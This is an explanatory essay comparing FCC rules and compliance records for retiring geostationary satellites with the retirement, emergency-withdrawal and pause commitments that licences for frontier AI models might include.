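# Satellite disposal commitments and what they suggest for shutdown conditions in frontier AI licences

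## How satellites are retired, and what it means to shut down an AI model

Satellite disposal means moving a spacecraft out of a busy region of space once its working life ends. Before a company can launch a geostationary satellite, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses private radio transmitters in the United States, requires it to commit to disposing of the satellite. The commitment typically falls due about fifteen years later. A government that licensed the most capable AI models might want a similar commitment from developers to take a model out of service when it is due to be retired, or immediately if it proves dangerous. Satellite operators have worked under these commitments for two decades, and orbital data show how many operators kept them.

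### The geostationary ring

A satellite in geostationary orbit circles the Earth above the equator at an altitude of about 35,786 km. One orbit at that height takes as long as one rotation of the Earth, so the satellite stays above the same point on the ground. A television dish can therefore stay fixed in one position, with no motor to follow the satellite.

There is only one such ring, and satellites in it must be spaced apart, mostly to avoid radio interference. Two neighbours on the same frequencies interfere with each other if a dish on the ground cannot separate their signals. FCC rules therefore place satellites two degrees of longitude apart, about 1,470 km along the ring, and require each one to stay within 0.05 degrees of its assigned position. At that spacing the ring has 180 positions, though satellites on different frequencies can share one. The FCC recently proposed to narrow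 the two-degree rule. Operators mostly objected, and the agency kept the spacing in *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), its rewrite of the satellite rules, partly to protect long-term investments in the orbit.

A geostationary satellite needs fuel to hold its position. The gravity of the Sun and Moon and the uneven pull of the Earth move it out of place, and the operator corrects the drift with small, regular burns known as station-keeping. *End-of-Life Disposal of Geostationary Satellites*, a 2005 survey by Jehn, Agapov and Hernández, describes where abandoned satellites go once the burns stop. Most swing back and forth around one of two stable longitudes, 75° East and 105° West, and cross other operators' positions on the way. A full swing around the eastern point takes between two and nearly five years. A few satellites swing past both points and cross almost every longitude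 in about a decade. In January 2005, the survey counted 143 objects swinging in this way, compared with 346 satellites still under control.

Satellites abandoned in low orbits eventually fall to Earth because thin air slows them, and this can take less than 25 years. At geostationary height there is almost no air. According to the European Space Agency (ESA) in *Falling to Earth takes a long time* (2021), a geostationary satellite launched in the time of the dinosaurs would still be in orbit today.

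The danger in any one year is small, as the FCC acknowledged when it adopted its general debris rules in *Mitigation of Orbital Debris* (2004). The FCC was concerned that debris accumulates and, over time, makes satellite services more expensive and less reliable. Jehn and colleagues projected the orbits of five satellites that their operators had raised too little in 2004. They found that Insat IIB, an Indian satellite whose lowest point was only 9 km above the ring, would pose a nearly permanent risk to working satellites over the next 200 years. The other four, with lowest points between 145 and 195 km above the ring, would stay at least 100 km clear of it throughout that period. They still drift through the band just above the ring, which working satellites use to change position.

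A collision would make matters much worse. Two satellites that collided above Siberia in 2009, in a far lower orbit, produced more than 1,000 pieces over 10 cm long, according to Nautilus' *Some Dead Satellites Refuse to Go Quietly to Their Graves*. A dead satellite can also burst on its own because leftover fuel and charged batteries store energy, so disposal includes venting the tanks and draining the batteries.

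### Why satellites go up and not down

Letting a dead satellite burn up in the atmosphere would be the cleanest solution, but bringing one down from geostationary orbit takes far too much fuel. A geostationary satellite travels at about 3,075 metres per second. To make its path dip into the atmosphere, the operator would have to slow it by nearly half, a change in speed (delta-v) of about 1,500 m/s.

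Raising a geostationary satellite's orbit takes much less fuel than bringing the satellite down. For a small rise, the delta-v is roughly v × h / 2r, where v is the satellite's speed (3,075 m/s), h is the extra height and r is its distance from the centre of the Earth (42,164 km). A rise of 300 km therefore needs 3,075 × 300 / (2 × 42,164), or about 11 m/s, which is less than one per cent of the delta-v needed to bring the satellite down.

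Operators push old satellites up into a graveyard orbit, a few hundred kilometres above the geostationary ring, and leave them there for good. A satellite stays clear of the ring only if its perigee, the lowest point of its new orbit, is high enough. Intelsat, an operator of communications satellites, sent the first one to a graveyard orbit in 1977, before any rule required it.

### Why a radio regulator polices debris

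Congress created the FCC in 1934, long before there were any satellites. Harbert and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Why Space Debris Flies Through Regulatory Gaps*, trace its role in space to the Communications Satellite Act of 1962 and the first commercial communications satellites, which made it the first federal agency to regulate space activity. Commercial satellites depend on radio, so their operators need a radio licence from the FCC. Among other agencies, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates launches, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration licenses satellites that photograph the Earth.

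A satellite's FCC licence permits a company to operate the transmitter on board. Three FCC staff members, Kensinger, Duall and Persaud, described the licensing process in a 2005 paper, *The United States Federal Communications Commission's Regulations Concerning Mitigation of Orbital Debris*. The company files a public application with technical details, outsiders can comment, and the FCC then grants or refuses the licence. A grant can carry conditions, which bind the holder for the whole term. In 2005 that term was typically fifteen years. The 2026 rewrite of the rules makes it twenty for most satellites, which lengthens the time between a company's commitment to dispose of a satellite and the date it must do so.

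The 1934 law does not mention debris. The FCC first took official notice of the subject in 1994 and claimed general authority over it ten years later. The Space Review's *The FCC's authority in regulating orbital debris* explains the agency's argument. The law allows the FCC to license radio only where this serves the "public convenience, interest, or necessity", and the FCC decided that the debris a satellite may leave is relevant to that judgement. The law also requires the agency to encourage more effective use of radio, and debris can prevent other satellites from using their licensed frequencies. Finally, operators steer satellites by radio, so the transmissions that the FCC licenses affect how the spacecraft move.

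James Dunstan, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, disputes the FCC's authority over orbital debris. In *FCC Continues to Ignore Warnings of Overreach on Orbital Debris Regulation*, he called it "shakier than ever" because courts have become less willing to let agencies read new powers into old statutes. He may well be right, but courts have had few chances to rule on the question. As The Space Review points out, an applicant in a hurry for a licence will usually accept a disposal plan as a condition, and a company that depends on FCC licences has good reason to avoid a long fight with the agency. The FCC has therefore been able to require disposal plans without a clear statute, largely because applicants need its licences. The 2026 rewrite carries the geostationary disposal requirements into the new rulebook.

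### Frontier AI models and their weights

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and influential case for regulating such models, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues narrowed the term to models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They admitted that this definition was too vague to put into law. The options they discussed included a licence to deploy such a model, and possibly one to develop it.

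Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so shutting it down depends almost entirely on who has both.

Many developers keep the weights on servers they control. Customers type into a chatbot, or connect their own software through a programming interface (an API), and the servers send back answers. The developer can cut off access at any time by refusing requests. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. There may then be thousands of copies on machines the developer doesn't know about, and it cannot instruct them to stop. A satellite operator that has lost the radio link to its spacecraft is in a similar position, although it knows there is only one spacecraft.

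### Three promises that go by one name

"Shutdown commitment" can refer to at least three different promises, and a licence would have to say which it meant.

Retirement is the planned end of a model's service, and it is routine. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists each model as active, deprecated (still running, with an end date announced) or shut down. On 2 June 2026, it gave notice that its image model gpt-image-1-mini would shut down on 1 December. Developers retire models mainly to save money. Anthropic, a rival developer, explained in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves. In the same document, it promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could bring any of them back.

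If a regulator wrote "retire" into a licence without defining it, a retired model could still be in use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept offering it to all paying subscribers of its chatbot and to others on request, as it announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic was open about this, and its reasons included users' and researchers' attachment to the model.

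Emergency withdrawal means taking a model out of service because of a danger or a government order. Developers' policies allow for this. For example, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page sets minimum notice periods for retirement "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a method of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, to be certain of complying (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*). The models had launched three days earlier, and Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

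A pause commitment comes earlier in a model's life. The developer promises not to train or release a model unless it meets stated safety conditions. Anderljung and colleagues proposed the underlying idea as an industry standard: developers should use the results of a risk assessment to decide how to deploy a model, and whether to deploy it at all. A developer that pauses has no customers for the model yet, but it gives up expected income and perhaps its lead over competitors.

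A satellite disposal promise most resembles a promise to retire an AI model. In both cases the end is foreseeable when the licence is granted, and by the time it comes the product has done most of what its owner built it for. The other two promises, emergency withdrawal and pausing, have weaker counterparts in satellite law. Under the 2004 rules, a satellite that is changing its orbit must stop transmitting if it causes unacceptable interference, which is a limited form of emergency withdrawal. The closest counterpart to a pause is in the 2026 rules, under which the FCC may now grant a licence before the operator has finished its disposal plan, but the operator may not launch until the agency has approved one (Perry and Goel, 2026, *Ground Control to Major Reform*).

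Retiring a satellite differs from shutting down an AI model in two ways. A satellite operator has to dispose of a machine that is old and perhaps failing, whereas a developer that hosts its own model only has to stop running it. A satellite's last months also bring in revenue at little extra cost, while an old model takes up computing capacity that its successor could use. Developers will therefore often want to retire old models even if no licence requires it. Problems would arise if a model were still earning well when its licence required the developer to withdraw it.

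### A promise that falls due late

In 2004 the FCC estimated that preparing the debris disclosure in a licence application would take five hours. Carrying out the disposal costs more. Some operators had been aiming for a graveyard orbit only 150 km above geostationary orbit, and Kensinger and colleagues reported that reaching the height in the new rule would use additional fuel worth two to three months of station-keeping. This would reduce a satellite's fifteen-year working life, and the revenue expected from it, by slightly less than two per cent.

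The FCC did not trust operators to give up those months voluntarily. An operator might want the extra income, or might keep an old satellite in place to preserve its priority in the international register of satellite networks. The damage from a bad disposal falls largely on other people and continues long after the period covered by the operator's business plan. An AI developer that accepted a shutdown condition to get a licence would face a similar problem. It gives up little when it makes the promise but may have to give up a great deal when the promise falls due, and by then it already has what it wanted from the regulator.

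Only about a third of the geostationary satellites retired worldwide between 1997 and 2004 reached a proper graveyard orbit, according to a count by Jehn and colleagues. That figure is often cited, but operators have done much better since.

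## What the FCC's disposal condition requires

The FCC had no general disposal rule in force until October 2004, so most operators who left satellites too low between 1997 and 2004 were not breaking one. An operator that applies for a US licence today files its own plan for disposing of the satellite and commits to a minimum height that the FCC has set for nearly all geostationary satellites.

### The plan filed with the application

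Under the 2004 rules, an applicant must describe how it will design and run its satellite to limit debris. The FCC wanted to know about debris the satellite might shed in normal use, the chance that it would explode and the chance that it would hit something large. An applicant for a geostationary position must also name any satellite close enough that the two might drift into each other's space, and explain how the two satellites will avoid a collision.

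The last part of the plan covers disposal. In it, the applicant states how much fuel it will reserve for the final manoeuvre, which altitude it has chosen and how it calculated that altitude. The FCC specified the result and left the design of tanks and thrusters to the operator. Foreign operators must file the same plan if they want to serve US customers with a satellite licensed elsewhere. The agency refused a blanket exemption for amateur radio satellites, but decided not to make operators insure themselves against claims for debris damage.

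The FCC can make the plan binding by writing it, or a particular disposal height, into the licence conditions. This matters most for satellites that the general rule does not cover. EchoStar-7, which led to the FCC's first debris penalty, launched in February 2002, a few weeks too early for the general rule to apply, so its operator's disposal duty came from the licence.

### The minimum height

The general duty is in the FCC's *End-of-life disposal* rule, numbered 47 CFR 25.283. At the end of its useful life, a geostationary satellite must move to an orbit whose perigee has an altitude of at least:

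36,021 km + (1000 × CR × A/m)

The FCC took this formula from the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, a forum of national space agencies. The fixed part, 36,021 km, is 235 km above the geostationary ring. The first 200 km keeps the dead satellite out of the band that working satellites use when they change position. The other 35 km is a margin for gravitational pulls, which can lower the satellite's perigee over the years once station-keeping stops.

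The second part of the formula allows for sunlight, which pushes slightly on anything it hits. Over months, this push stretches a circular orbit into an ellipse whose low end dips towards the ring. CR, the solar radiation pressure coefficient, measures how strongly the satellite's surface responds to the light. It is about 1 for a surface that absorbs all light and 2 for a perfect mirror facing the Sun. A is the area the satellite presents to the Sun in square metres and m is its mass in kilograms, so A/m is large for a lightweight satellite with big solar panels. The factor of 1,000 converts the product into kilometres of extra height.

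A satellite with an end-of-life mass of 2,000 kg, an area of 40 m² and a CR of 1.5 has an area-to-mass ratio of 40 / 2,000, or 0.02 m²/kg. The sunlight term is 1000 × 1.5 × 0.02, or 30 km, so the minimum perigee is 36,051 km, 265 km above the ring. With twice the area and the same mass, the satellite would have to go up 295 km. A satellite gets lighter as it burns fuel, so using its launch mass would give too low a minimum perigee.

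The rule sets a minimum perigee, so a high average altitude is not enough to meet it. A satellite whose orbit runs between 200 km and 330 km above the ring averages 265 km but fails, because the fixed part of the formula alone requires a perigee 235 km above the ring. All five satellites whose orbits Jehn and colleagues projected would fail for the same reason.

The rule also gives the operator permission to use its control frequencies away from its assigned position while it moves the satellite to its disposal orbit. The operator must plan those transmissions to avoid interference and coordinate them with any satellite network they might affect. The permission depends on meeting the height requirement, so on a strict reading an operator that stops too low also loses its permission to transmit during the move.

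### Venting fuel and discharging batteries

Once the satellite is in its final orbit, the operator has to vent the remaining propellant, discharge the batteries and release the pressure in any tanks. The FCC's 2004 rules described how to keep the satellite in this state, by leaving the fuel line valves open and the batteries in a permanent state of discharge. The operator has to wait until the final orbit to take these steps because a satellite without fuel cannot correct its orbit.

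An operator is excused from discharging a satellite's stored energy only if technical failures beyond its control prevent it from doing so. The FCC's *End-of-life disposal* (2015) text required operators to discharge "all stored energy sources", but the text in force in early 2026 omits "all". Presumably this leaves room for small amounts of energy that an operator cannot practically release.

### Three ways out of the height requirement

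The height requirement applies "barring catastrophic failure of satellite components", a phrase the rule does not define. A satellite that loses its radio link or its main engine would seem to qualify for the exception, but on a plain reading one that has only run short of fuel would not, because none of its components has failed. The exception also does not mention whether the operator could have foreseen the failure, whereas the venting duty excuses only failures beyond the operator's control. An operator that keeps a deteriorating satellite in service until it fails might therefore escape the height requirement, although the FCC could argue that the satellite's useful life had ended earlier.

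The general rule applies "unless otherwise explicitly specified in an authorization", so an individual licence can allow a lower orbit or require a higher one. An operator can also ask the FCC to waive the requirement for good cause, as it can with the agency's other rules.

The third exception has had the largest effect. The minimum height does not apply to satellites launched before 18 March 2002, the day the FCC released its proposal for the debris rules. Commenters had said that the cost could be significant for satellites already in orbit. Their owners had planned fuel and revenue around the old practice and had no way to refuel the satellites. The exemption covers only the height, so the duty to vent and discharge applied to old satellites too.

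A satellite launched just after the cut-off with a working life of fifteen years would have retired in 2017. A few satellites launched after the cut-off failed early or had shorter lives, but the general height requirement applied to almost nobody until the mid-2010s, more than a decade after the FCC adopted it. Any improvement in disposal before then needs another explanation, such as international guidelines, terms in individual licences or a change of habit among operators. Today the exemption covers only satellites more than 24 years old.

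A similar exemption for AI models already in service would run out much sooner. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 less than two years after releasing it.

### How the due date moves

An operator must dispose of its satellite at the end of the satellite's "useful life", but the rule does not define when that is for geostationary satellites. Their operators decide for themselves, within the limits of the licence. The FCC was more exact about low orbits, where the mission of a satellite that can steer ends when it can no longer avoid collisions. An operator relying on the atmosphere to bring the satellite down has five years from that point.

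Those limits have been flexible. An operator could apply to extend its fifteen-year licence by up to five years at a time if it gave the FCC certain information. The FCC acknowledged in its 2026 order that it had routinely extended geostationary licences to twenty years.

Operators can also extend a satellite's working life by giving up the north–south burns that hold it above the equator, which use most of its station-keeping fuel. The satellite then swings a little north and south each day. Under the 2004 rules, the operator needs no advance permission but must write to the FCC within 30 days of its last north–south burn and give a new expected end of life that allows for the disposal manoeuvre. Another spacecraft can also extend a satellite's life. In 2019 the FCC authorised Space Logistics, a servicing company, to dock with Intelsat 901 and take over its station-keeping. The agency expects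 refuelling in orbit to become feasible soon, and it has asked for comments on whether a geostationary licence might then be renewed for another twenty years.

Operators extend satellite missions for legitimate reasons. A satellite that still works and has fuel for disposal is worth keeping, and a longer life spreads the cost of building it. But each extension means that an older satellite has to carry out the disposal manoeuvre, and the operator that wants the extension also judges whether the satellite is fit to do so.

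The new rules set the licence term at twenty years, so they drop the provision for five-year extensions. TechFreedom wanted to keep the fifteen-year term because of "zombie sats", old satellites that stop responding to their operators. The FCC disagreed, saying that operators retire satellites for engineering reasons and not because a licence has run out, and that annual regulatory fees give them a further reason to remove dead ones. The FCC is probably right about how operators behave and, if so, the end of the licence term does little to make them dispose of satellites on time.

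The new twenty-year term is longer partly because it starts earlier. It will run from the day of the grant, while the old term began once the satellite was working in orbit. A satellite launched three years after its grant would therefore have seventeen years left. Holders of existing licences will have one year after the new rules take effect to ask for the longer term.

A proposal still open for comment could also affect the timing of disposal. To stop companies from holding on to empty orbital positions, the FCC has suggested that a position should become available to other companies if its holder removes a satellite and doesn't fill the position within a year. But an operator whose replacement satellite was running late would then have a new reason to leave the old one in place, where it would use up the fuel it needed for disposal.

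### From the 2020 update to Part 100

The FCC (2020) made the first broad revision of its 2004 rules, updating them for all kinds of orbit. It also asked for comments on performance bonds tied to successful disposal, an idea discussed later. Much of the update was delayed because rules that require companies to supply new information need approval from the White House budget office. The FCC (2024) put the revised debris plan and the provision for licence extensions into effect only in August 2024, nearly four years after publishing the update. The update did not change the height formula for geostationary satellites.

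On 22 July 2026 the FCC voted to replace Part 25, the chapter of its rules that contains the disposal condition, with a new Part 100. DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026) describes the change as an overhaul of the whole licensing process. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), Carr called it a licensing "assembly line", in which the FCC presumes that an application within the rules serves the public interest. He named orbital debris as one of the core responsibilities that the new process would keep.

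The vote did not bring Part 100 into force. The FCC left the date to a public notice from its Space Bureau, which handles satellite licences, and different rules may start on different dates. Part 25 applies until then. The FCC planned to open the first yearly application window under the new system on 1 January 2027.

The geostationary disposal requirement moves into section 100.260 with its substance unchanged. The section also requires a licensee to follow the plan it submitted, so the FCC no longer has to write the plan's terms into each licence to make them binding. The licensee must tell the agency within 30 days if it changes the plan significantly. It must now also limit the risk of an accidental explosion, whereas Part 25 asked applicants to state that they had addressed that risk.

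The application itself relies more on certificates. A geostationary applicant certifies that it will follow the disposal rule and that the satellite's design allows its stored energy to be removed. It also certifies that the chance of small debris or a meteoroid disabling the satellite and preventing disposal is no more than 1 in 100. Applicants for other orbits must also certify that each satellite has at least a 90 per cent chance of successful disposal, and must state how much fuel they will reserve for it. The new list for geostationary applicants includes neither of these two requirements, though their plans must still show how they will comply with the disposal rule. Leaving out the fuel requirement is odd, since geostationary disposal depends on having enough fuel.

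### Licence first, plan later

The FCC had already let some operators put off filing their debris plans, as it did for Amazon's Kuiper satellites in 2023. Under Part 100, any applicant whose design will meet all the standard debris criteria can do this by asking for a conditional grant. The applicant must certify that it will submit a full plan at least six months before the satellite is mounted on a rocket, and that the finished satellite will comply with the rules. An applicant that wants a waiver of a debris rule cannot use this route.

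The order is slightly looser than Perry and Goel's summary suggested. The operator may not mount or launch the satellite until it has submitted a compliant plan, and may not begin operations until the FCC has expressly approved that plan. The difference is small in practice, because few companies would launch a satellite they might not be allowed to operate.

NASA objected that an operator finishing its plan so late would find it harder to change the design, and suggested that the FCC allow the delay only by waiver. A satellite six months from integration with its rocket already has its tanks and thrusters, so if a reviewer found the fuel reserve too small, enlarging it would require an expensive rebuild. The FCC replied that applicants must certify compliance at the start, so they will have to design for it, and that six months is longer than some of its current reviews take. Amazon argued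 that the delay could improve designs, since operators would no longer hold back improvements for fear of slowing their applications.

The condition's effectiveness depends largely on whether the FCC would refuse a finished satellite. Its formal position is strong because the operator proceeds at its own risk, the grant can end automatically if the operator fails to meet the conditions, and other companies can inspect the plan once it is filed. The pressure to approve would also be strong, since the satellite would be built and the launch booked. Even so, the FCC can still refuse approval for as long as refusal would make a difference.

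The FCC has fewer options after launch. It conceded in the order that fixing a violation may be "technically impossible" once the satellite is in space. Under Part 100, an operator with a history of breaking the rules will lose the presumption in favour of its next application and will have to show that the new satellite serves the public interest. If the FCC terminates a licence, the operator must keep control of the satellite until it has "deorbited". That term fits a satellite falling to Earth better than one left in a graveyard orbit.

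The new rules add little checking at the end of a geostationary satellite's life. Two commenters, Howard and Stilwell, suggested that the FCC verify operators' certificates periodically or at random after granting a licence. The agency declined because of the work this would create for licensees and its own staff. It will require operators in other orbits, but not geostationary operators, to file safety reports twice a year, and has asked whether those reports should list failed disposals.

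## Where the one-third figure comes from, and the record since

The FCC does little checking when a geostationary satellite retires, but outsiders can usually tell where it went. The US military tracks objects larger than about a metre at that height and publishes their orbits. ESA copies the orbits into a database, which its debris analysts use to count how many retired satellites reached a proper graveyard orbit. The one-third figure comes from the count for 1997–2004, which Jehn and colleagues presented in 2005.

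Of the 117 geostationary satellites that retired worldwide in those eight years, operators raised 39 high enough to meet the international recommendation. They raised another 41, but not high enough, and abandoned 37 without any disposal manoeuvre. The one-third figure includes only the 39 that met the recommendation, so a satellite that went up 195 km counts as a failure, just like one that never moved.

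### How the analysts sorted the satellites

The US military publishes each orbit as a "two-line element set", a short string of numbers that gives the orbit's size, shape and tilt at a given moment. Jehn and colleagues picked out objects that circled the Earth between 0.9 and 1.1 times a day, on nearly circular paths tilted less than 20 degrees from the equator. There were 869 such objects at the end of 2004. They then used the history of each orbit to work out what the object was doing.

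A working satellite stays at almost the same longitude. If its operator abandons it in the ring, it starts to swing around one of the stable longitudes. If the operator raises it, its orbit takes slightly longer than a day, so it falls behind the Earth's rotation and drifts steadily west. *Reorbiting of Satellites in High Altitudes*, a 2009 update of the count by Jehn, Rossi and colleagues, dated each retirement by the last manoeuvre they could detect or, if the operator had made none, by when the satellite left its assigned position.

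The 2005 study counted a satellite as having gone high enough if its perigee was at least 250 km above the ring. The international formula that the FCC adopted requires roughly that height for a typical satellite, so the analysts may have misclassified a few borderline cases.

Tracking data have two larger limits. They show where a satellite went but not why, so a satellite that suddenly failed looks the same as one whose operator ignored the guideline. They also don't show whether the operator vented the tanks and discharged the batteries.

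### Who met the recommendation in 1997–2004

The results varied widely between owners:

| Owner | Met the recommendation | Raised too little | Abandoned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 13 | 5 | 26 |
| Russia | 3 | 3 | 26 | 32 |
| Intelsat | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Japan | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| China | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Others | 14 | 19 | 2 | 35 |
| All | 39 | 41 | 37 | 117 |

These figures show how well operators followed a voluntary guideline, so one-third is not the success rate of the FCC's licence condition. The FCC's general rule was in force for less than three months of the period, and its minimum height applied only to satellites launched since March 2002. Some older satellites may have had disposal terms in their own licences, but the count does not separate them.

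American operators, however, met the recommendation with 8 of 26 satellites, or 31 per cent, compared with 33 per cent worldwide. Owners outside the United States, Russia and China met it with 52 per cent of theirs.

The American share depends partly on which satellites count as American. Jehn and colleagues listed Intelsat separately, while NASA's *USA Space Debris Environment, Operations, and Policy Updates* (2012) included Intelsat's satellites among those of the United States. Combining the two rows gives 16 of 37, or 43 per cent. The American row also contains government satellites, which the FCC does not license. Two of the five American satellites that retired in 2004 belonged to the government. One was a weather satellite that went to a proper graveyard orbit, and the other was an experimental NASA satellite that did not.

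Of the 18 American satellites that missed the recommendation, 13 left the ring but stopped too low. Most American operators evidently accepted that they should move an old satellite out of the way. Russia, by contrast, abandoned 26 of the 29 satellites it failed to dispose of properly, and those 26 made up 70 per cent of all satellites abandoned worldwide.

### Later counts, and why they differ

Sources that extend the record past 2004 give different totals. SpaceNews reported an ESA estimate that 159 satellites retired between 1997 and 2005, of which 64 met the guidelines. The year-by-year table in *Observing the Geostationary Ring* (Jehn, Klinkrad and Schildknecht, 2007) gives 136 retired and 49 compliant for the same period. The table in the 2009 update gives 135 and 50.

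The three counts of abandoned satellites are nearly the same (40, 40 and 39), so the totals differ mainly in how many satellites operators moved. The source of the extra 23 in the SpaceNews report is unclear. The two tables are probably more reliable, since they list each year separately and nearly match. The success rate is similar in all three sources, at 36 or 37 per cent in the tables and 40 per cent in the news report.

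Analysts also revise the figures for recent years as they discover more retirements. For 2006, Jehn and colleagues first counted 7 successes among 16 satellites. SpaceNews later reported 8 of 17, and the 2009 update gives 9 of 19. For 2007, the same SpaceNews report gave 11 of 12, and the 2009 update adds one more satellite, which its operator had abandoned.

The table below shows the trend. Its first three rows group the yearly figures from the 2009 update. Most of the single-year figures come from successive editions of an ESA inventory of objects near the ring: ESA's *Classification of Geosynchronous Objects* (2013), ESA (2014), Flohrer (2015) and ESA (2019). The 2017 figures are also ESA's, as reported by the journalist de Selding in *Orbital debris mitigation report card 2017*.

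| Year of retirement | Satellites retired | Met the guideline | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 63 | 20 | 32% |
| 2001–2004 | 54 | 19 | 35% |
| 2005–2008 | 62 | 38 | 61% |
| 2012 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| 2013 | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 2014 | 18 | 13 | 72% |
| 2017 | 19 | 16 | 84% |
| 2018 | 16 | 14 | 88% |

The success rate hardly changed until 2004 and then rose quickly, though not every year. Operators succeeded with 11 of 13 satellites in 2007 but only 7 of 12 in 2008, when they left three in the ring and did not raise two others high enough.

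A separate American count had similar results. In *A New Look at the GEO and Near-GEO Regimes*, Johnson (2011), then NASA's chief scientist for orbital debris, reported that more than 160 satellites retired between 2001 and 2010. About 80 per cent of them moved to disposal orbits, and about 70 per cent of those got at least 200 km above the ring. So about 56 per cent of all the retired satellites reached that height, which is a slightly easier test than the formula.

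The most recent figures come from the tenth issue of ESA's annual report on the space environment (ESA, 2026). Over the last decade, operators attempted disposal for 85 to 100 per cent of the geostationary satellites retired each year and succeeded with 70 to 90 per cent. ESA named 2015 and 2022 as exceptions. De Selding reported in *Most geo satellites retired in 2015 violated orbit-debris guidelines* that more than half of the satellites retired that year missed the guideline.

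ESA warned that its compliance figures are estimates that can change from one edition to the next. There are also only 14 to 20 retirements a year, so one satellite shifts the rate by five to seven percentage points, and the difference between 2017 and 2018 is not meaningful. The rise from a third to more than three-quarters is far too large to be noise of this kind.

An easier test doesn't explain it either. ESA now counts a disposal as successful if the satellite meets the formula in a nearly circular orbit, or if its perigee is high enough to keep it out of the protected region for 100 years. That region extends 200 km above and below the ring. Under the second option, some satellites could pass despite missing the formula by a few kilometres. But all 14 satellites that passed in 2018 had perigees at least 275 km above the ring, so they would have passed in 2005 too.

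### Why the success rate rose

Part of the early improvement came from a change in whose satellites were retiring. Russia owned 27 per cent of the satellites that retired in 1997–2004 but, judging by the difference between the 2005 and 2007 counts, only 6 of the 35 (17 per cent) that retired in the following two years. Between the two periods, the worldwide success rate rose from 33 to 49 per cent. Without Russia, it rose from 42 to 52 per cent. Russia's poor record therefore made the original figure understate how well most other operators did, and its smaller share of later retirements exaggerated how fast they improved.

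International guidelines probably account for some of the remaining rise. A 1999 United Nations report set out the advice of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, that operators should move a geostationary satellite to a graveyard orbit before its fuel runs out. The recommended height also changed as engineers learned more about how such orbits evolve. Johnson described it rising from 50 km above the geostationary ring to 150 km and then to 300 km or more. An operator that planned for one of the earlier heights and reached it would still count as a failure under the later formula.

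Some organisations achieved high disposal rates without a regulator. According to the 2009 update, ESA raised 10 of its 11 retired geostationary satellites by at least 300 km after adopting a resolution on debris in 1989. The other satellite had failed.

But countries that agreed to the guideline did not always follow it. Russia and China both belong to the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, which wrote the formula in 1997, and in 1997–2004 they met it with 3 satellites out of 37. SpaceNews reported that three committee members, the United States, India and China, each failed to raise a satellite high enough in 2012. The American one was GOES-7, a government weather satellite.

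Operators also had their own reasons to clear the ring. An operator usually wants to put a new satellite in the old one's position, and a dead satellite drifting past endangers everyone's working ones. Heiner Klinkrad, then acting head of ESA's debris office, told SpaceNews that proper disposal was in operators' interest. That interest doesn't explain why they raised their satellites high enough, though. An operator can free its own position by raising the satellite a few dozen kilometres, and Jehn and colleagues noted that some kept only enough fuel for that. The remaining risk then falls mostly on other companies. Self-interest alone would lead to many partial disposals, which is what happened with American operators in 1997–2004.

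Self-interest also existed well before the success rate rose, though it may have become stronger as the geostationary ring filled up. Johnson found that the number of working satellites there grew by seven or eight a year until 1999 and by about twelve a year over the next dozen years, passing 400 by 2011. That growth would make a gradual improvement more likely, but it is harder to connect with the sudden improvement after 2004.

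Newer satellites are another possible cause, since their builders knew about the guidelines and could set aside fuel for disposal from the start. Minguijon Pallas and Noomen (2018), in *GEO satellites end-of-life disposal*, grouped almost 1,000 satellites by launch date instead of retirement date. Fewer than 40 per cent of those launched in the late 1970s complied, compared with close to 70 per cent of those launched in 1992. They could not calculate reliable rates for later launches because many of those satellites were still working.

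This is good evidence that satellites launched later did better, but weaker evidence that their design was the reason. A satellite launched in 1992 went up five years before the committee agreed on its formula. By the time it retired, operators were also more used to disposal than they had been when a satellite launched in 1978 retired. Satellites launched later generally retired later, and the study's results do not separate the effects of the two dates.

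Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether a satellite's age explains poor disposal. Russia blamed the 2007 failure of Gorizont 26, launched in 1992, on the satellite's age and promised to do better with newer ones, SpaceNews reported. Yet Johnson cites a NASA relay satellite that reached a graveyard orbit more than 300 km above the geostationary ring at the age of 27. China's Chinasat 22A, launched in 2006, got only 39 km above the ring when it retired in 2018, according to ESA. A new satellite makes disposal easier for an operator that intends to do it, but doesn't create that intention.

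### A comparison with low orbits

Low Earth orbit, the region below about 2,000 km, helps test the self-interest explanation. International guidelines also cover it and allow a dead satellite to stay there for up to 25 years. But satellites in low orbit do not have fixed positions above the ground, so an operator that abandons one does not block its own replacement.

Many satellites in low orbit come down within 25 years whatever their operators do, so ESA also calculates rates for those that would otherwise stay up too long. In each year of the last decade, operators tried to dispose of between 20 and 85 per cent of these and succeeded with between 5 and 85 per cent. Under the stricter five-year limit that ESA now applies to its own missions, they succeeded with between 5 and 65 per cent. Apart from the two exceptions, even the worse years for geostationary satellites had success rates that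 would be high for low orbit.

The success rate in low orbit has been rising, and ESA attributes some of the increase to large constellations, fleets of satellites that a single company launches and retires in bulk. When ESA projected how debris would grow, it assumed that operators would successfully dispose of 15 per cent of ordinary satellites, based on what it had observed since 2017, and 90 per cent of satellites in constellations for which it had no better information. The difference also fits the self-interest explanation, because a company with hundreds of satellites at similar heights is likely to put its own fleet at risk if it leaves dead ones among them.

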